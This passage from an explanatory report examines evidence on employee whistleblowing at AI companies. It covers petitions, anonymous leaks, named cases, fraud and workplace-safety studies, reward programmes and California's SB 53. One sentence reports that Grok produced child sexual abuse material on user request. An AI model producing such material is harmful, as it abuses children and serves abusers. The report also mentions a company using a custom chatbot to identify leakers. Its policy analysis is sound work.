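Employees who want to stay can instead act together. In February 2026, hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter about a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, which wanted to use Anthropic's models without the company's restrictions on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The signatories asked their own leaders to refuse the same demands. Within days, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon and said the agreement kept limits on both uses. The letter may have strengthened those limits, but OpenAI might have asked for them anyway.

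Unlike a single report, a petition shows that many employees share a concern. It also protects the people who sign, because a company can dismiss one engineer much more easily than 300. A long list of names may do more than the petition's text to persuade colleagues who had kept quiet because everyone else seemed calm.

A petition usually has to be general enough for hundreds of people to accept, so it suits policy questions better than evidence about one test. The evaluator couldn't circulate the log to 300 colleagues without exposing it, and most of them wouldn't know whether the test had been adequate. Signatories may also have less legal protection than they expect. US labour law protects employees who act together over pay and working conditions, but it may not cover a petition about how a customer uses a model, and it excludes supervisors.

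A petition's effect probably depends on who signs it. *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Facing Pressure From Within* (International Business Times, 2026) cites an Axios report that a small group of elite researchers had unusual influence over their companies' policies. Some had publicly criticised their employers and pushed for stronger safety measures and government oversight. Axios linked this influence to OpenAI president Greg Brockman's decision to abandon plans for additional political spending.

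These researchers have bargaining power that most employees lack. Companies had competed for the most sought-after with pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and sometimes gave them favourable vesting terms. Losing five of them may end a research programme, whereas the analyst at the ordinary firm could collect five signatures and have almost no effect. Even at frontier developers, this bargaining power protects employees unevenly, as the disputed dismissals at OpenAI in October 2026 suggest.

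People with less power often go to journalists anonymously. In September 2025, more than 30 current and former xAI workers who labelled and reviewed training material for Grok reported that the model had produced child sexual abuse material when users asked for it. AIWI lists this among 16 anonymous disclosures between March 2025 and February 2026. In another, which resembles the evaluator's case, insiders said in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut safety evaluations of its main models from months to days and had tested earlier versions instead of the ones it released.

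An anonymous leak can include operational detail that a petition leaves out, and the leaker may keep their job. But a journalist cannot easily show readers that an unnamed source is reliable, and the company may find the source anyway. According to another disclosure, OpenAI's security team gave a custom version of ChatGPT access to internal messages, email and documents, and used it to work out which employees had seen information that later appeared in the news.

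### AIWI's review of named cases

AIWI's six named cases extend beyond frontier developers. Besides Gebru, Jones and Daniel Kokotajlo, who refused OpenAI's exit agreement, they include:

- **Frances Haugen**, who disclosed internal Facebook documents showing that the company knew its products caused harm. AIWI says her testimony shaped the EU's Digital Services Act and Britain's Online Safety Act.
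- **Jack Poulson**, who spent about a month asking Google for an explanation of its plan for a censored Chinese search engine and then resigned. Google later ended the project.
- **Lukasz Krupski**, who reported safety concerns at Tesla. AIWI says his reports to US regulators contributed to a recall of 2 million vehicles.

In all six cases, AIWI found that the person had tried internal channels before going outside the company, and that the company had changed something. At least half of the six people had legal support. Three went on to found organisations that work to hold AI companies to account. Krupski won both of his legal cases and about £10,000 in compensation, but remains unemployed.

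The outcomes counted as "changed something" range from cancelling a search engine to updating an image filter, and it is often unclear how much one person contributed. AIWI is fairly careful about attributing influence, and says the direct link between Kokotajlo's case and later legislation is unknown. Politicians and other employees also protested against Google's Chinese search engine, so Poulson's resignation might have made only a small difference. AIWI relied on public sources and did not contact the companies.

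The more serious problem is that any collection of famous whistleblowers leaves out the cases that never became public. No journalist writes about a manager who reruns a test after a short conversation with an evaluator, or about an evaluator who gives up when the manager refuses. The collection therefore cannot show how often raising a concern works.

Suppose employees at each of two companies raise 1,000 concerns. The first company resolves 900 internally and the second resolves 100. At each company, five people whose concerns weren't resolved go to the press, and each of the five gets something changed. A researcher who collected the public cases would find that employees at both companies tried internal channels first, then went to the press, and got some change every time. Yet reporting would have worked for 905 concerns at the first company and 105 at the second.

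People may also be more likely to remember public cases that succeeded. If 50 people went to the press and only the five who achieved something were remembered, a collection of well-known cases could show a success rate of 100%. AIWI considered more than 70 cases and published 22, which could add further selection bias. The finding that everyone first raised concerns internally also depends on the sample, since half the people in Beri and Baker's 30 cases went outside their organisations first.

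The same caution applies to the anonymous disclosures. OpenAI accounts for six of the 16 and xAI for five. Those companies may behave worse than their competitors, but they may also have more staff willing to talk, or more reporters asking questions. AIWI infers that anonymous reporting is far outpacing public disclosure. That could be right, but AIWI is comparing 16 anonymous cases from one year with six public ones that it selected from a much longer period.

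Aschenbrenner, Kim and the OpenAI executive are not known to have brought about changes at their companies. Adding them to AIWI's named cases would lower the share that led to change from six out of six to six out of nine. Collections of named cases probably also exaggerate the personal danger of raising concerns, because people whose managers thanked them and fixed the problem rarely become known as whistleblowers.

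## What whistleblower laws and hotlines achieve

Researchers can avoid some of the bias in collections of famous whistleblowers by starting from a list of frauds or companies rather than people. Most who do this have studied finance, where fraud leaves records that outsiders can count. A few have studied workplace safety, which is closer to what worries AI staff.

### Who uncovers fraud

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) examined 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. The researchers started from shareholder lawsuits, removed those that looked frivolous, and read about 800 news articles per case to work out who first exposed the fraud. For Enron, they credited the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal rather than Sherron Watkins, the employee usually called the whistleblower.

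Of 216 corporate frauds, people outside the company's management revealed 152. Employees uncovered 17% of those 152, more than any other group. Journalists and industry regulators each uncovered 13%, auditors 10.5% and the SEC about 7%. In the remaining cases, the company revealed the fraud itself, often after a change of managers or a financial crisis. Employees therefore uncovered only 27 of the 216 frauds, or about one in eight.

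The true share could be higher, because if an employee secretly tipped off a journalist, the fraud would be recorded as the journalist's discovery. The study also leaves out frauds that nobody caught and those that a company stopped early, perhaps because an employee spoke to a manager. It is good evidence that employees matter in exposing fraud, but it can't show what proportion they expose.

### Hotline reports, fines and lawsuits

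The best data on internal channels come from NAVEX, which runs Anthropic's hotline. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) uses these data to analyse nearly two million reports made to more than 1,000 listed US companies. Companies that received more reports later had fewer and smaller government fines and major lawsuits.

*Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018), the researchers' summary of an earlier draft, compares companies one standard deviation apart in hotline use, roughly the gap between an average company and a fairly heavy user. Over three years, the heavier user had 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and paid 20.4% less in settlements. The researchers found no sign that heavy hotline use led to more reports to regulators.

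More reports can be a good sign because companies have problems whether or not anyone reports them. Suppose two companies each have 100 problems a year. Staff at the first report 60, and managers fix 50 of those. Staff at the second report 20, and managers fix 15. The first company has three times as many reports but 50 unfixed problems that could end in court, compared with 85 at the second.

Hotline use may not be the reason for the fewer lawsuits, though. Companies that used their hotlines heavily also tended to be older and more profitable, and those with weak corporate governance used theirs less. Good managers might both encourage reports and avoid lawsuits for other reasons. The data could also be biased the other way, because companies with unusually serious problems should have more reports and more lawsuits, which would hide some of the hotline's benefit.

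Human resources issues such as harassment and discrimination made up 54.9% of reports, workplace safety 8.1% and accounting only 0.7%. Much of the benefit may therefore come from settling personnel disputes before anyone sues, which is more encouraging for the hiring analyst than for the evaluator.

A large number of hotline reports could also hide a lack of reports about AI. NAVEX's *2026 Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report* (2026) covers 2.37 million reports from organisations with about 77 million employees, or roughly three per 100 employees. At that rate, a developer with 5,000 staff would receive about 150 reports a year, and its hotline could appear to work well even if none of them concerned an unsafe model.

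### Does the threat of a report deter misconduct?

A whistleblower law could do most of its good by deterring misconduct before there is anything to report. Wilde (2017), in *The Deterrent Effect of Employee Whistleblowing on Firms' Financial Misreporting*, looked for this deterrent effect at companies where an employee had already blown the whistle. The sample contained 317 listed companies whose employees had complained to the US labour department about retaliation between 2003 and 2010, according to POGO's *Whistleblowing Linked to Decrease in Financial Misconduct*. Compared with similar companies, the companies in the sample became less likely to misreport their finances and less aggressive in avoiding tax, and the change lasted at least two years.

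The sample includes only whistleblowers who filed retaliation complaints, so it misses those whose companies treated them well. Some companies in the sample may also have been at their worst when the employee complained, in which case they might have improved anyway.

Whistleblowers may also lead to heavier penalties. ASU News' *Whistleblowers help regulators bring stiffer penalties* (2017) describes research in which companies paid penalties of $30.5 million in cases with a whistleblower and $8.7 million in cases without one. Prison sentences were 41.9 months with a whistleblower and 22.5 months without. But the researchers could not tell whether prosecutors had used the whistleblower's information, and a bigger fraud probably has more witnesses who could report it.

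The strongest study of deterrence is *Did the Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?* (2022), by Berger and Lee. The Dodd-Frank Act introduced rewards for people who report securities fraud, but it applied to almost every listed company at once, which left no obvious comparison group. Berger and Lee used state pension funds' shareholdings to form one. Some states already rewarded people who exposed fraud against the state, which could include fraud at a company whose shares the state's pension fund owned. Companies in those funds' portfolios therefore already faced the risk that someone would report them for a reward, while others first faced it in 2011.

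The estimated probability of fraud fell by 12–22% among the newly exposed companies relative to the others. Another study estimated that 11.2% of large listed companies commit fraud. If that is right, 112 of every 1,000 such companies would be committing fraud, and a 17% fall, the middle of the range, would stop about 19 of them.

Berger and Lee measured fraud indirectly, using the F-score, a formula that estimates from a company's accounts how likely it is to have misstated them. This lets them include fraud that nobody caught, but a lower score might only mean that managers learned to produce less suspicious accounts. They did not weigh the programme's costs, although Chicago Booth's *Do Whistleblowing Laws Work?* reports that audit fees did not rise significantly.

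### Protection without a reward

The evidence on legal protection alone is more mixed. Dyck and colleagues found no sign that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's ban on retaliation encouraged employees to expose fraud. Employees' share of fraud detections fell from 18% to 13% after the act. The drop doesn't prove that fewer employees came forward, because auditors' share rose from 6% to 24% over the same period, which would have lowered everyone else's. The data also end only two years after the act. Still, the result is consistent with how rarely workers won cases under the act.

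Two studies of workplace safety are more positive. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) examined what happened after large increases in unemployment benefits, which make losing a job less costly. Employees sent the regulator more safety complaints, and the regulator found more violations and imposed more penalties. Many of the extra complaints must therefore have had some merit. The effect was concentrated in companies where retaliation seemed more likely.

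A seminar version, *The effects of retaliation costs on employee whistleblowing*, estimates that a law that completely prevented whistleblowers from losing their jobs would increase complaints by 36.9%. No real law does this, and the figure is extrapolated from benefits that replace only part of a worker's wages. It would be a poor guide to how the invented evaluator would act, because unemployment benefits are trivial compared with $1 million in shares. But the general finding that people report more when dismissal would hurt them less probably applies to AI staff.

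Johnson, Schwab and Koval (2022), in *Legal Protection Against Retaliatory Firing Improves Workplace Safety*, measured injuries rather than complaints. From the 1970s, courts in many US states barred employers from firing workers for reasons that violated public policy, including whistleblowing. Fifteen states had such a rule by 1980 and 42 by 1990. Workplace injuries and illnesses fell by 11–13% in states that adopted it, starting the following year. The rule also protected workers who claimed compensation for an injury, so the fall can't all be attributed to whistleblowing.

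Laws passed by state legislatures reduced injuries less on average than the court-made rule, which let workers seek punitive damages everywhere. These statutes reduced injuries substantially only where employers faced large penalties. This is probably the most useful result in the literature for anyone drafting an AI law. SB 53's public penalty for retaliation, up to $10,000, looks far too small by this standard, though employees can also sue for damages.

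The court-made rule also helped more in workplaces with trade unions, perhaps because unions told workers about their rights and supported their claims. Few AI researchers have a union, so advice services may have to provide some of that information and support.

### When protection brings false reports

Protection could backfire if people who expect to be fired file weak reports to save their jobs. *Whistleblower Protection* (Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider, 2018) tested this in a Hamburg laboratory with 600 participants, nearly all of them students.

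In each round, an employer decided whether to break a rule. Breaking it earned the employer money and harmed a bystander. An employee who knew what the employer had done could send a report to a prosecutor. The prosecutor saw only the report and decided whether to pay for an investigation. Finally, the employer could dismiss the employee. Half the employees were less productive than an available replacement, so their employers had a financial reason to dismiss them even if they hadn't sent a report.

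The table compares a version without protection with one in which any report made dismissal impossible.

| | No protection | Protection for any report |
|---|---|---|
| Less productive employees who reported real misconduct | 76% | 97% |
| Less productive employees who reported when nothing was wrong | 23% | 81% |
| More productive employees who reported real misconduct | 64% | 89% |
| More productive employees who reported when nothing was wrong | 14% | 38% |
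| Reports that were true | 71% | 58% |
| Reports that prosecutors investigated | 93% | 65% |

Protection encouraged honest reports, but prosecutors learned to take reports less seriously, and employers broke the rule as often as before. Another version protected employees only if an investigation confirmed the misconduct. It had far fewer false reports and less misconduct.

Copying that last version into law would be a mistake. Employees in the game always knew the truth, but the evaluator could be wrong in good faith. A law that protected only confirmed reports would remove the protection that the reasonable belief standard gives in such cases.

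False reports were also unusually easy to make in the game because they cost nothing, required no evidence and looked identical to true ones. Real officials can ask for documents and reject obviously empty complaints, but only if they understand the documents. Having technical staff review reports may therefore limit the harm from false ones more than a stricter legal standard would.

### Paying for information

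Reward programmes pay whistleblowers a share of the money that their information helps the government recover. Under the False Claims Act, which covers fraud against the US government, the share is 15–30%. In securities cases, the information must be original, the sanctions must exceed $1 million, and the reward is 10–30% of the sanctions, according to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). Chicago Booth describes a former surgeon in Brazil who reported a kickback scheme at a medical-devices company. The company paid a $30 million penalty, and the surgeon received $4.5 million.

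Most people who send tips receive no payment. In its first ten years, the programme received more than 52,000 tips and paid 214 people, about one for every 240 tips. It paid more than $60 million to 48 people in fiscal 2025, down from $255 million a year earlier, according to Outten & Golden (2026).

*SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (Smoak, 2026) reports that awards in fiscal 2026, which ended in September, were more than double the previous year's. The increase seems to be mainly in the number of awards, because in August *SEC Whistleblower Awards in FY 2026 Reach Historic Low in Average Size* (Wang, 2026) described only a marginal rise in total payouts.

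Rewards also depend on how much the agency enforces. WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026) reports 348 SEC enforcement actions and about $1.1 billion in monetary relief for fiscal 2026, a continued decline. When the agency imposes fewer large sanctions, it pays fewer large rewards, even if the tips are good.

There is reasonable evidence that rewards encourage people to disclose information. Dyck and colleagues found that employees uncovered 41% of frauds in health care, where companies often bill the government and the False Claims Act can apply, compared with 14% elsewhere. The difference remained after they allowed for regulation and for how hierarchical each industry was. But their percentages imply that employees uncovered only about nine of 22 health care frauds, so a few cases either way would change the 41% figure a lot.

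Rewards don't seem to have led to many bad claims. Frivolous shareholder lawsuits were no more common in health care than in other industries. Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021), in *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs*, studied court decisions that increased rewards under the False Claims Act. After those decisions, people filed more lawsuits and the government joined a larger share of them, which suggests that the average quality did not fall.

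For AI, the best argument for rewards is that they could offset what an employee stands to lose. In the earlier example, the evaluator's expected loss from reporting was $477,000, and even certain victory in court would not have removed it. Berger and Lee also found that the state reward laws deterred more fraud where the rewards were larger.

However, copying the SEC's formula into SB 53 would achieve almost nothing. The act caps fines at $1 million per violation, and the SEC's formula pays only when sanctions exceed $1 million. Even without that threshold, the largest reward for one violation would be $300,000, which is less than the evaluator's expected loss. The EU's maximum fine of at least €15 million could support a reward of €1.5 million to €4.5 million, but only if the AI Office imposed a fine that large.

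If a dangerous model breaks no law, there is no fine to share, so rewards would encourage reports of violations but not the reports that American law protects least. A share of the fine could also tempt someone to let a violation grow before reporting it, or to skip an internal channel that might have fixed it quickly. The SEC reduces the second temptation by treating a report as made on the date the person reported internally, if they contact the agency within 120 days.

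A fund for AI employees who lose their jobs after a well-founded report might work better. It could pay out without a fine or a violation, and the study of unemployment benefits suggests that such support encourages useful reports. With the example's 40% chance of dismissal and $300,000 salary, a payment of one year's salary would reduce the evaluator's expected loss by up to $120,000, but most of the loss would remain.

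### From accounting fraud to AI

Fraud is unusually well suited to whistleblowing because the law defines it, companies keep records that can prove it, and the SEC can demand documents and impose fines. The table compares it with the two invented cases.

| | Accounting fraud | Biased hiring model | Possibly dangerous frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a legal test? | Yes | Yes, in discrimination law | Often only whether the company kept its own promises |
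| What would prove it? | Accounts, invoices and emails | Applicants' ages and results | Test results, which may be incomplete or disputed |
| Who could act? | The SEC and prosecutors | Employment agencies and courts | The EU's AI Office; California's attorney general if the company broke SB 53 |
| Is there a loss to measure? | Usually | Yes, among rejected applicants | Often not until it is too late |

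The hiring model is fairly similar to fraud, so the finance results should mostly carry over. Insiders may matter even more in hiring. Katyal describes a 2018 complaint that Facebook let employers show job advertisements only to men. The people affected were hard to find because they didn't know which advertisements they hadn't been shown.

The frontier case is much harder. Part of Dyck and colleagues' explanation probably still applies: employees are good at detecting fraud because they come across the evidence in their ordinary work, while outsiders have to search for it. If anything, this should be truer of an unreleased model, which has no equivalent of the auditors, analysts and short sellers who study a listed company's accounts. But those outsiders also help to confirm what an employee says, and without them an evaluator may be the only person to notice a problem and still fail to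 convince anybody.

The size of the deterrent effect is less likely to transfer to AI. A finance director who considers falsifying the accounts knows that it is illegal and can imagine the fine, but an executive who shortens a safety test may think that the model is safe and that no regulator would object. An AI whistleblower law therefore might not reduce dangerous decisions by as much as 12–22%.

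The workplace safety studies are a better match in that they concern danger. But a safety inspector has written standards and can see that a machine lacks a guard. Injuries are also common enough for researchers to count them before and after a law changes. Nobody could repeat that study for catastrophic AI risks, because there are only a handful of frontier developers and, so far, few serious accidents. Researchers could do a similar study for ordinary AI, for example by comparing discrimination complaints about hiring software in states with strong and weak protection.

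### What AI risk experts think

Because there is so little direct evidence, expert opinion has some value. Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, asked 76 experts about 27 ways to reduce four kinds of risk: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democracy, harmful bias, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Depending on the risk, 66–75% agreed that whistleblower protection would effectively reduce it, and 99% thought such protection feasible. The researchers included it among eight priority measures. Agreement was higher for incident reporting and the sharing of security information, at 70–91%.

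These figures show how plausible the idea seems to specialists, but they don't measure how many accidents it would prevent. Only about six of the 76 respondents worked in industry. More importantly, the survey assumed that each measure would be legally required, well executed and overseen by competent regulators. Those are the conditions most in doubt for AI whistleblowers, so an expert could agree with the survey's statement and still expect SB 53 to achieve little.

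### How to judge SB 53

SB 53 should eventually produce some evidence of its own. *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment report, describes generating evidence about AI risks for future policy as one of the act's main purposes. From January 2027, the act requires California's attorney general to publish anonymised, combined information each year about the reports covered employees have made.

The number of reports made under a law will be as hard to interpret as the number made through an internal channel. Mechtenberg and colleagues point out that, outside a laboratory, researchers usually can't tell whether a law has failed to encourage reports or has deterred the misconduct that people would have reported. An anonymous survey asking covered employees whether they have seen something reportable, and what they did about it, would help distinguish the two.

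In the first few years, how individual cases are handled will probably be more informative than the number of reports. A clear success would be a report like the evaluator's that led the attorney general to obtain the logs and the company to finish the test, and the evaluator still had the same job a year later. A hundred reports that nobody in the office could assess would be a failure.

California could also compare what employees report with the critical safety incidents that companies disclose. Suppose that over several years companies disclose 20 incidents and employees report 10, five of which the companies had also disclosed. If employees are equally likely to report disclosed and hidden incidents, companies are disclosing about half of them, and the true total is around 40. Employees will probably concentrate on incidents they think the company has hidden, which would make 40 too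 high. Even so, five confirmed incidents that companies had failed to disclose would be strong evidence that the law was worth having.
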